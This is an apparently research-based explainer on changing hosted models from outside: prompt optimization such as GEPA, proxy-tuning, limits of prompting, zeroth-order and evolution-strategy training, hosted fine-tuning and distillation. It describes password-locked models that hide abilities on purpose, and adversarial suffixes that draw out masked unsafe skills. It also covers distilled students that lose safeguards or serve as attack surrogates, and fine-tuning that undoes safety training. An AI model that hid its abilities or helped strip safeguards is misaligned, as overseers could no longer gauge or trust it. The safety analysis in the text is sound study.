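GEPA keeps every prompt that achieves the best score on at least one validation task, unless another prompt scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. It then picks one of these at random to revise, favoring prompts that lead on many tasks. Always revising the prompt with the best average score tends to get the search stuck on variations of a single idea. On four benchmarks, GEPA's selection rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

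Agrawal and colleagues measure resource use by the number of rollouts. A rollout is one run of the system on one task, including scoring, and can involve several requests to the model. The table shows their results for Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model.

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
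| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (fact checking) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on every benchmark. GEPA scored higher on five of the six, and its average score was 6 percentage points higher. The often-quoted figure of 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA's whole rollout budget was about six times smaller than GRPO's on average.

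GRPO might have done better with more rollouts. It raised the average by only 3.7 points, and Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. They trained only a small set of added weights in the main comparison, but say that training all the weights gave a similar result. GEPA's largest gains came on HotpotQA and HoVer, where the model has to search for documents in stages. The optimized HotpotQA prompt instructs the model to use the second search to look for whatever the first one missed. The model could presumably already follow this advice but hadn't been given it. On AIME, where describing the procedure helps less, changing the weights worked better, but only by about two questions out of 30.

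GEPA needs only the target's text output, because the customer scores it. It raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed OpenAI model, from 53.0 to 65.2 on the same six benchmarks. Prompts optimized entirely on Qwen3 8B raised the same model's average to 62.0. A customer could therefore get about three quarters of the improvement by searching on a free surrogate model, without querying the target during the search.

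### When the search finds nothing

Prompt optimization fails on some tasks even with a large budget. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two prompt optimizers on Qwen3-4B, GEPA and a method that uses reinforcement learning to train a second model to write system prompts. Both raised the score on IFBench from 35% to about 39%. On AIME 2025, both stayed within a quarter of a point of the starting score of 47.0%.

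They explain the difference by splitting the variation in prompts' measured scores into two parts. Suppose the search tests each of many prompts on K questions and samples M answers to each. Then, approximately,

variance of measured scores = v/(KM) + variance of true scores

where v is the average of p(1 − p) and p is the chance that a given prompt leads to a correct answer on a given question. The first term is sampling luck. The second measures how much the prompts really differ, and only this part can guide the search.

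If a prompt is tested on 30 questions, with one answer to each and an even chance of getting each one right, luck alone gives its measured score a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. If the prompts' true scores typically differ by 2 points, the prompt with the highest measured score is probably ahead by luck. On IFBench, the true differences between prompts were larger than the sampling noise, but on AIME they were smaller.

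More training questions reduce the noise, but on AIME they also shrank the true differences between prompts. A prompt that helped with one problem hurt on another, so the prompts looked nearly equal when averaged over all 30 problems. Gao and colleagues therefore trained on only the two problems where the choice of prompt mattered most. This raised AIME 2025 accuracy from 47.0% to 54.0%, and the same prompt improved results on three other mathematics competitions. The gain depended on which problems were used. A second pair gave 50.1%, and training on one particular problem alone lowered accuracy to 45.0%. On Qwen3-1.7B, the best pair raised accuracy by little more than a point.

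The successful prompt told the model to write out its unedited thinking, including doubts and dead ends. GEPA's prompt instead contained advice about a particular kind of geometry problem, which suggests it had memorized part of the training set.

*What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) found similarly uneven results when varying the examples shown to the model that rewrites the prompt. It compared nine strategies on Qwen3.5-9B, and none was best on all five datasets. Showing only failures gave the largest average gain, 8 points, but most of that came from one mathematics set, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. The average gain on the other four was about 1.5 points, and accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell by 3.1 points. A customer has to test an optimized prompt on examples that weren't used in the search, because the search score can overstate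 the improvement.

### Steering the output from outside

A customer can also leave the prompt alone and change what happens to the model's output. Proxy-tuning, which Zhao and colleagues describe briefly, does this at the level of single tokens. The customer fine-tunes a small model that they control and keeps an untuned copy of it. At each step they add the difference between the two to the large model's logits:

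z = z_large + (z_tuned − z_untuned)

If fine-tuning raised the small model's logit for "sofa" by 2 and left the others unchanged, adding that change to a large model's logits would raise its probability of "sofa" from 0.10 to 0.45. This combines the large model's general ability with the change in behavior taken from the small pair.

The method needs the large model's logits at every step, so it doesn't work with text-only access. An API that offers logit bias could apply part of the shift on the provider's side, but the shift changes after every token, so a 500-token answer would take 500 requests.

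BBox-Adapter, another method covered by Zhao and colleagues, doesn't need the large model's output probabilities. The customer trains a small model, the adapter, to rank text by how well it suits the task, and uses the ranking to choose among the large model's outputs. The ranking can only select from what the large model generates. If each sample has a 10% chance of being good, a batch of 16 contains at least one good answer 81% of the time, but at 1% this falls to 15%. An adapter that edits answers can produce ones that were not among the samples, but any knowledge it adds has to come from the customer's own model.

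Both methods leave the hosted model unchanged. The customer must run extra software on every request, and reranking also multiplies the number of queries per request.

### What a prompt can't change

Petrov and colleagues studied the limits of prompting by examining attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different parts of a text. For each token, an attention layer divides 100% into shares among that token and the ones before it, then averages their contents, weighted by those shares. Fine-tuning can change how the layer sets the shares, but a prompt placed in front of the text can only take up part of the total.

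Suppose a token splits its attention 60, 30 and 10 among three parts of the user's text. If the prompt takes half, the shares become 30, 15 and 5, and their proportions stay the same. Write t for the layer's output without the prompt and α for the share that the prompt takes. For a prompt of length one, the new output is

t′ = αw + (1 − α)t

where w depends on the prompt but not on the user's text. The prompt pushes the output in a fixed direction, and the text affects only how hard it pushes. A longer prompt provides more directions. This holds exactly for the first attention layer. Later layers receive inputs that the push has already altered, so their attention can change, though in a more limited way than weight changes allow.

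Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small models, using prefix-tuning, which inserts trained vectors at every layer and is more powerful than any soft or hard prompt. They trained one model to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while the best prefix got 0%. In contrast, when a model had been trained on four tasks, a single prefix vector was enough to select any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. A prefix could also combine two of the tasks, sorting the numbers and then adding one to each, with 93% accuracy.

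A prefix reached only 1% on counting how often each number occurs, which was a new skill for the model. Petrov and colleagues also trained a low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a small addition to the model's weights, with the same number of adjustable values, and it reached 92%. The number of adjustable values therefore doesn't explain the prefix's failure.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes change attention patterns considerably in large language models but still perform badly, and concludes that fixed attention can't be the reason. Petrov and colleagues have also become more cautious. They called soft prompts and prefixes strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning in the 2023 workshop version of their paper, but only "potentially" less expressive in the April 2024 version.

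A model's training distribution also limits what prompts can do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) studies models trained to predict flips of a coin whose bias could be anything. A prompt made of flips gives evidence about the bias, and more flips narrow the model's estimate around one value. If the new task instead uses two known kinds of coin, one mostly heads and the other mostly tails, the best predictor assigns probability to only those two biases. No series of flips can put the model in that state. Soft prompts improved the model's predictions but didn't make them optimal either.

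### Why some proofs say a prompt can do anything

Several theorems seem to contradict these limits. Petrov and colleagues later proved, in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), that a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* shows that one fixed model of finite size can compute any computable function given the right prompt. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that a soft prompt can make even a one-layer network with random weights approximate a broad class of functions.

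The first two theorems show that a suitable model exists, but not that GPT-6 or Claude is one. Petrov and colleagues explain that their universal model never has to change its attention pattern, so the theorem is compatible with the failed sorting experiment. Hsu and Lai allow random weights, but their soft prompt has to encode the whole function, which the network merely reads out. Someone who already knows the function therefore has to construct the prompt.

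Hard prompts are also limited by how many of them exist. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, but there are about 10³⁰¹ ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. At temperature zero, a fixed model turns each prompt into one set of answers, so most sets are out of reach. Covering them all would take prompts of at least 61 tokens, even if every prompt gave a different set of answers. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that, for certain sets of questions, no model can produce every possible set of answers with prompts whose length grows only polynomially with the length of the answers.

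They also proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, even for a single question and answer, which means no known algorithm can always do it efficiently. GEPA can still find useful prompts because this result concerns the worst case, but a failed search is weak evidence that no good prompt exists. Making prompts longer doesn't reliably help. Yu and colleagues found that when a prompt is much longer than the task, it tends to outweigh the question, and the model gives the same answer to every question with the same length and final token.

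### Drawing out an ability and adding one

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because the prompt doesn't bring it out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt makes the model show it. A prompt that supplies the ability doesn't count. For example, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French-English dictionary.

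To study hidden abilities, researchers built models that they knew had such abilities. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to do their best when a password appeared in the prompt and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For programming, the weaker model had 1 billion parameters. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning without the password.

Recovering the hidden performance took very little data. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked other kinds, and sometimes abilities locked with a different password. Poor demonstrations worked less well, even in large numbers. Without good ones, reinforcement learning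 still recovered most of the performance if the available demonstrations weren't too bad and the researchers could recognize a good answer.

One example can't teach a weak model to program well, so the speed of the recovery is evidence that the ability was already there. The password is also a prompt that works, so the difficulty lies in finding it. If it were three random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there would be 10¹⁵ possibilities, and a nearly correct guess might score no better than any other, which would leave a query-only search with nothing to guide it. Fine-tuning can get around the lock without finding the password. Real models' abilities aren't usually locked behind random strings, and the study predates GEPA, so it doesn't show how much a modern prompt search would recover from an ordinary model.

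Petrov and colleagues argue that the success of adversarial suffixes shows that current safety training masks unwanted skills instead of removing them, since a prompt is unlikely to create a skill from nothing. An attacker who wants such a skill may therefore need only the right prompt, and fine-tuning access mainly makes eliciting the skill faster and more reliable. If the developer has kept the relevant knowledge out of the model, the attacker has to get it elsewhere, then put it in the prompt or train it into the weights.

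## Can zeroth-order methods change the weights themselves?

Teaching a model a new skill by changing its weights normally takes gradients, but since 2023 researchers have also done it without them. They change all the weights at random, measure whether the model's performance improves, and adjust the weights accordingly. These methods need only the model's scores, but each score must be measured with altered weights, which a customer can't load through an API that only runs the model.

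### Two forward passes and a random seed

Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO, a memory-efficient zeroth-order optimizer, in 2023. It applies the two-point estimator to a model's weights θ. Each step works as follows:

1. Choose a random seed and use it to generate a Gaussian direction u, with one entry for every weight.
2. Add su to the weights, where s is a small number, and compute the loss on a few training examples.
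3. Subtract 2su and compute the loss on the same examples.
4. Add su again to restore the original weights.
5. Multiply the slope between the two losses by u to get the gradient estimate g, and update the weights: θ ← θ − ηg.

For a model with 13 billion weights, u is a list of 13 billion numbers, and storing it would double the memory needed. But a computer generates random numbers with a fixed formula, so the same seed always produces the same u. MeZO regenerates u each time instead of storing it, so it needs no more memory than running the model. Ordinary training needed up to 12 times as much memory in Malladi and colleagues' tests, mainly because it stores intermediate results for the backward pass. On a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, MeZO could train a model with 30 billion weights, while full fine-tuning with gradients could train only one with 2.7 billion.

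The same trick makes the result very small to store. Anyone with the original model can replay the training run and rebuild the tuned model from one seed and the slope from each step. At two bytes per step, 20,000 steps take up about 40 kilobytes.

### Why billions of weights didn't make it hopeless

Malladi and colleagues argue that MeZO's speed depends on the effective rank of the curvature around the current weights, not on the number of weights, d. They proved that if this rank is at most r, MeZO is slower than gradient descent by a factor proportional to r. Under the worst-case theory, by contrast, one pair of evaluations makes about 1/d of the progress of a gradient step, so 20,000 steps on a model with 13 billion weights would achieve almost nothing.

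Their evidence is indirect because measuring r directly on a large model required too much computation. Earlier studies had found low effective rank in other neural networks. In their own tests, training a small set of added weights was about as slow as training all the model's weights. Their theory predicts this if r sets the speed, but it would be surprising if d did.

The argument also depends on pretraining. MeZO worked only when a prompt presented the task as ordinary text to complete, which makes the task resemble what the model has already learned, so the weights have to change relatively little.

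The main tests used OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, with 1,000 training examples for each of 11 tasks. MeZO took 20,000 steps, 32 times as many as the 625 for gradient-based fine-tuning. That is a large increase, but far smaller than a factor of billions. The best of three MeZO variants came within a point of gradient-based fine-tuning or beat it on seven tasks, and trailed it by 3 to 14 points on the other four.

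Because MeZO doesn't need a gradient, it can also optimize accuracy directly. On RoBERTa-large, this worked almost as well as optimizing the usual loss when classifying film reviews (92.7% accuracy compared with 93.3%), but much less well when sorting questions by type (68.6% compared with 94.3%). Accuracy changes only when an answer goes from wrong to right or back, so many small improvements don't affect it.

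More recent results are less favorable to zeroth-order methods. In *Zeroth-Order Riemannian Optimization on Fixed-Rank Manifolds for LLM Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on OPT-13B, using the same rules to choose each final model. On the inference task RTE, MeZO reached 60.4%, their own zeroth-order method reached 69.4%, and a LoRA trained with gradients reached 83.4%. MeZO and full fine-tuning had tied on this task at 70.8% in 2023, so a weak gradient baseline probably contributed to that tie. But on a reading task with longer texts, the gradient method ran out of memory on an 80 GB processor, while the zeroth-order methods needed about 39 GB.

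### Evolution strategies on whole models

MeZO tries one direction per step. An evolution strategy (ES) tries a whole population, and for years researchers assumed that a model with billions of weights would need an enormous one. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used 30. In each round, they made 30 copies of the model, added Gaussian noise of size σ = 0.001 to every weight, and scored the copies on training questions. They then applied the usual ES update, but with a normalized score Zᵢ and with the factor 1/σ absorbed into the step size α:

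θ ← θ + (α/N) Σᵢ Zᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is copy i's noise, and Zᵢ is its score minus the population's average, divided by the scores' standard deviation. A copy with an average score therefore adds nothing to the update, and one with a below-average score moves the weights opposite to its noise.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Qiu and colleagues compared ES with two gradient-based reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and the older proximal policy optimization (PPO). All three methods had the same number of attempts at training questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the better of two GRPO settings shown for each model.

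| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES did best on every model using the same settings throughout, although Qiu and colleagues tuned the other methods separately for each model. They suggest that reinforcement learning is noisy because it makes random choices at every token, while each ES copy answers deterministically and differs from the others only in its weights. In a second experiment, which rewarded short answers, models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to output meaningless symbols unless they were penalized for drifting from the original model. Models trained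 with ES didn't do this even without a penalty. That experiment used only two training prompts and eight test prompts, so it is weak evidence of a general advantage.

### Cheaper noise and larger populations

Generating and applying separate noise to every weight of every copy is slow. In November 2025, Sarkar and colleagues introduced EGGROLL, which builds the noise for each weight matrix from two thin matrices:

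E = (1/√k) ABᵀ

If the weight matrix is m by n, A is m by k and B is n by k. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with k = 1, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The copies also share most of the computation, because the processor multiplies the inputs by the original matrix for the whole population at once and then adds a correction that takes little compute for each copy. With large populations, this made training billion-parameter models about a hundred times as fast as with ordinary ES. Training reached up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model.

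Each perturbation is low-rank, but the update sums many of them, so it isn't confined to low-rank changes. Sarkar and colleagues proved that the EGGROLL update approaches the ordinary ES update as the number of weights d grows, even with k = 1.

Like their result for ordinary ES, this proof requires σ to shrink faster than 1/√d. It also requires a limit on how quickly the curvature changes. For some simple cubic functions, the difference between the ES update and the true gradient is proportional to σ²d. This error never disappears if σ shrinks exactly as fast as 1/√d, and it grows without limit if σ shrinks more slowly.

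For 7 billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012, and Qiu and colleagues used a σ roughly 84 times as large. The condition describes what happens as models grow, so no single value of σ can violate it. But such a large σ makes it doubtful that the theorem explains their success.

Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL was competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. They used populations of over a million in a separate test, where they trained a small language model from scratch with integer weights. Pretraining needed large populations, so results with 30 copies seem to depend partly on starting from a pretrained model.

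### Why about 30 copies can be enough

When a model with 7 billion weights is updated using 30 perturbed copies of itself, nearly all of each update is noise. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (November 2026), Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues calculated that for every unit a model moves in a useful direction, it moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant ones. They also found that a model can keep improving even when all 30 copies score worse than it does. They work at the same company laboratory as most of the researchers who ran the original experiment.

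An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose that noise with σ = 0.001 lowers a model's score by 10 points on average, because the model is near a peak and almost any large random change hurts. Suppose also that some directions are better than others, so the copies' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. Nearly all the copies then score between 7 and 13 points below the original. Their ranking still shows which directions are better, and the formula for Zᵢ subtracts the average loss of 10 points.

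The update averages 30 directions, so most of their noise cancels. With Qiu and colleagues' settings, the update is about 11 times shorter than a single perturbation. The damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the update causes about 120 times less damage, or 0.08 points instead of 10. In Dailey and colleagues' formulas, the expected gain from moving in a better direction is 0.5 points if the differences between copies come entirely from the slope. The model therefore improves by about 0.42 points, even though every copy was worse than the original.

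The same calculation explains why larger populations soon stop helping much. For population size N, the expected improvement in this example is 0.5 − 2.5/N, which is zero with 5 copies, 0.42 with 30 and just under 0.50 with 1,000. More copies reduce the noise but don't add to the useful part of the step. Dailey and colleagues found that the gain per update leveled off at a population of about 30 for Qwen2.5 7B on small Sudoku puzzles.

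The damage from noise in their formula depends on the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Billions of nearly flat directions add little to that sum, which is why a low effective dimension matters here as it does for MeZO. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites work finding that a few directions account for most of the improvement in fine-tuning, and another study in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks when only 13 parameters were changed.

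Training with σ = 0.0001 made much less progress, even though smaller noise would produce better copies. Accuracy jumps irregularly when the weights change very slightly, so tiny perturbations mostly measure these jumps. Moving only toward the best of the 30 copies also worked less well than averaging all of them.

The required population also depends on the model and the score. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. After 300 updates, using 16 copies instead of 64 reduced the average reward by 0.035 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.003 for the 3-billion-parameter model.

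In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) studied scores that count only right and wrong answers. If two perturbed models tie by getting the same number right, the pair provides no information. With 16 questions per round, 19% of pairs tied on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so two independent pairs would both tie only about 4% of the time.

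Training with two pairs nevertheless failed, because dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference between two scores, however small, into a step of the same size. Once Cho and Han removed this normalization, two pairs were enough to improve the larger models. A 0.5-billion-parameter model still didn't improve on GSM8K, apparently because it was too weak at the task. Ba and colleagues found that normalization helped in their experiments, so its effect may depend on the population size.

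### Where evolution strategies still lose

The large lead over reinforcement learning on Countdown didn't carry over to broader tests. Ba and colleagues gave ES and GRPO equal computation and measured how often a single answer was correct and how often at least one of 32 answers was. They trained the first three models below on GSM8K and averaged the results over six tests. They trained the last model on harder mathematics and averaged over four mathematics tests.

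| Model | One answer: before | GRPO | ES | Best of 32: before | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO was better on all four models when only one answer counted, and ES made the largest Qwen model slightly worse. ES did better when the model had 32 tries. Ba and colleagues explain that GRPO concentrates probability on a narrower set of solutions, which makes the first answer more reliable but leaves fewer alternatives. Most users read only one answer, so GRPO's advantage is usually more useful. ES suits tasks where a program can check many attempts and pick a correct one.

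*Hyper-ES* (2026) uses GRPO to find promising directions, then switches to ES. This may improve ES, but it requires gradients, which ES alone does not.

The random movement may also harm a model's other abilities. Ba and colleagues found that ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did. According to Dailey and colleagues, *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found that the total distance is within a few percent of that of a random walk. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that models lose earlier abilities as a result.

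Ba and colleagues dispute this. They note that the evidence came from one model, one training task and one test of earlier abilities, and they suspect that the model overfit a small training set. In their own experiments, models mostly kept their performance on other tasks, and the researchers could undo most of the small weight changes without losing much of the improvement. They still warn that repeated training on new tasks might preserve old abilities unevenly.

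### An API doesn't let customers write weights

All these methods evaluate the model at weights other than its current ones. MeZO needs the loss at θ + su and θ − su, and ES needs a score for each perturbed copy of the model. An inference API, which only runs a model, lets customers choose the input x but always uses the same θ. A customer can generate the random direction u locally but cannot add it to the provider's weights.

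More queries can show in greater detail how a model's answers depend on its input, but not how those answers would change if a weight changed. Researchers often call ES a "black-box" method, which can be misleading here because the person doing the training must be able to alter the model being trained. Only the score can come from a black box, such as a test program or another company's model.

An ordinary API customer can't use these methods because they require loading altered versions of the model. The number of queries alone wouldn't rule them out. Dailey and colleagues' Sudoku run tested 30 copies of the model in each of 500 rounds, for a total of 15,000 different versions. Each copy attempted 800 puzzles, which adds up to 12 million answers. That is about 15 times as many queries as the larger of AISI's two attacks on deployed classifiers, but a well-funded customer could attempt it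 if the API accepted altered weights.

A provider could offer this kind of access without revealing the weights. The customer would send a seed and a noise size, which take only a few bytes, and the provider would generate the noise, add it to the weights, run the model and return the answer. EGGROLL's perturbations have the same form as LoRA adapters, and existing software can run many adapters on one model at once. If a provider let customers upload their own adapters to a closed model, customers could train it by ES without seeing its weights. Providers currently block these methods by refusing to run altered versions of their models, and there is no mathematical barrier beyond that refusal.

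Some APIs let customers set a logit bias, which is a very limited form of write access. Adding a fixed number to a token's logit has the same effect as changing one bias term in the model's output layer. A customer could optimize these numbers by zeroth-order search. But the change is the same in every context, so it can make "sofa" more likely throughout an answer but can't limit the increase to places where the word is appropriate.

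People who already have the weights, whether published by the developer or stolen, can compute gradients themselves, so they don't need zeroth-order methods to get around missing ones. MeZO and ES are useful to them for training on cheaper hardware and for optimizing scores that have no gradient.

### Hosted fine-tuning

Hosted fine-tuning gives customers much of the benefit of gradients without write access to the weights. The customer sets the training objective by choosing the examples, and the provider computes the gradient. This is far more efficient than ES because each training step uses a slope for every trainable weight, while each perturbed copy of the model in ES returns only one score.

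The provider can inspect those examples and test the new model before the customer uses it. These checks matter because experiments cited by Casper and colleagues showed that a few harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training. A service that reports the training loss also gives customers numbers that the ordinary API may hide.

A customer could in principle run a zeroth-order search through such a service by changing the training examples and testing each resulting model. But every evaluation would require a complete training job, and repeating the Sudoku experiment this way would take 15,000 of them.

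OpenAI is closing this route for its self-serve customers. After the restrictions of May 7 and July 2, 2026, the final cutoff for new training jobs is January 6, 2027. On January 14, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and all models fine-tuned from them. A customer who trains one of these four models on the last possible day will have about a week to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer. After January 6, self-serve customers won't be able to change the weights of models on OpenAI's platform, even indirectly. Anyone with suitable hardware can still fine-tune open-weight models, with or without gradients.

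## Can a user copy a model's behavior into weights they control?

A customer who can't alter a provider's model can still use distillation, which means training a different model (the student) on answers from the stronger one (the teacher). The customer holds the student's weights, so they can compute its exact gradients instead of estimating them from queries, which is the main difficulty of zeroth-order optimization. The queries only supply training data, so the customer can collect the answers once and reuse them for any number of training steps and students.

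According to *KDFP* (2026), Bucilua and colleagues introduced the idea of copying one model's behavior into another. In 2006, they compressed large classifiers by training a small model on synthetic data from a large one. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's whole output distribution. An API that returns only text does not provide that distribution, which leaves customers with something closer to the 2006 method.

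### Training on text and training on probabilities

With text-only access, the customer collects prompts x and the teacher's answers y, then fine-tunes the student to make those answers likely. *SODA* (2026) gives the loss as

L_text(θ) = − E[log q(y | x; θ)]

where q is the probability that the student, with weights θ, gives to the teacher's answer, and E is the average over the collected pairs. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with the teacher's answers as the examples.

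If the customer could read the teacher's full next-token distribution p, they could compare the two models at every position. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) gives this loss, which in the same notation is

L_full(θ) = E[ Σₜ KL( p(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ q(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ) ) ]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σᵥ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)], where v ranges over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions p and q match and positive otherwise.

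The table below shows the difference for the cat sentence. The teacher's probabilities are the same as before, the student's are invented, and all other tokens are grouped as one. The last two columns show how strongly a training step pushes each of the student's logits up or down.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push, full distribution | Push, if the teacher wrote "floor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
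| mat | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| floor | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 | +0.60 |
| sofa | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| others | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

When the student trains on the teacher's full distribution, each token's score is pushed by the teacher's probability for that token minus the student's. When it trains only on text, the written token is treated as having probability 1 and every other token 0. The student already gives "floor" too high a probability, and training on this example raises it further.

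The errors cancel over many examples. The teacher writes "mat" half the time, so the average push on "mat" is 0.50 − 0.25, the same as in the third column of numbers. When the teacher writes the answers, the two losses differ on average only by the teacher's randomness, which changing the student can't affect. Here the average text loss is 1.42, of which 1.22 is the teacher's randomness and 0.20 is the divergence. So hiding the probabilities makes each example less informative but doesn't change what the student would learn from unlimited examples.

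Training a student only on the teacher's text has a second drawback that is harder to fix with more data. The student isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes, and after one error it may have to continue a text unlike anything in its training data. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student generate text and comparing the student's and teacher's next-token distributions along it. This requires the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher didn't write, which a text-only API doesn't return.

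Researchers have found partial substitutes. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a third model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and reward the student for answers that this model misclassifies as the teacher's. In *EvoOPD*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) get written feedback from the teacher, then use a model that has seen the feedback to produce detailed training signals on the student's own attempts.

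Text also mixes the teacher's decision with its wording. For a web agent, a model that operates websites, the useful part may be which button to click. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* reports that a small student performs significantly worse when it must also learn the teacher's wording.

### A student is not a fine-tuned target

Fine-tuning changes the target model's behavior while building on its existing capabilities. Distillation trains a separate student model to imitate the target, which remains unchanged, including its refusals. The student has its own size and gaps in knowledge. Fine-tuning a leading model to write legal summaries would give a company that same model adapted to the task, whereas distillation gives it a student that imitates the target's summaries and may fail on a case the target would have handled.

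A copy can nearly match the original model on easy material. Chi and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on text from GPT-5-Chat, and it became comparable to its teacher on a chat evaluation scored by another AI model, GPT-4o. Everyday chat is a favorable test because a good model of that size can already answer many of the questions, so the result is little evidence of how well copying works for long programming tasks or advanced mathematics.

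Distillation should be quick when the student already has the ability, as in the password experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues. A student close to its teacher may only need to learn which of its existing skills to use. A student that lacks the underlying knowledge needs far more examples because it has to learn that knowledge from them.

The student may not keep the teacher's safeguards. It doesn't inherit the classifiers around the teacher, and it learns refusals from the teacher only if the customer's prompts trigger them and the customer leaves them in the training data. Anthropic considers illicit copies unlikely to retain safeguards, though it has published no measurements of this. Even if the student learned to refuse, anyone with its weights could easily train that out. The student's developer, not the provider, decides whether to add new safeguards.

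A user could also use the student as a surrogate for attacks on its teacher, since the student's gradients are available. The student would have to resemble the teacher closely, because even a sibling model worked much less well as a surrogate in tests by Hayase and colleagues.

### The campaigns made public in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers had used resellers to get around this.

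| Company | Exchanges | What the requests targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

The total averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately. But usage varied widely. Anthropic counted only "hundreds" of accounts for Moonshot, which implies an average of at least 3,400 exchanges each. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

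DeepSeek allegedly used some of its requests to have Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and a developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. The student then learns from its own attempts, which the teacher scores, instead of imitating the teacher's answers. A judge model scores replies in a text-only attack in much the same way. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours nearly half of the campaign's traffic had moved to it. A distiller doesn't depend on any particular version of the target, but an attacker may have to start over when a provider replaces a model.

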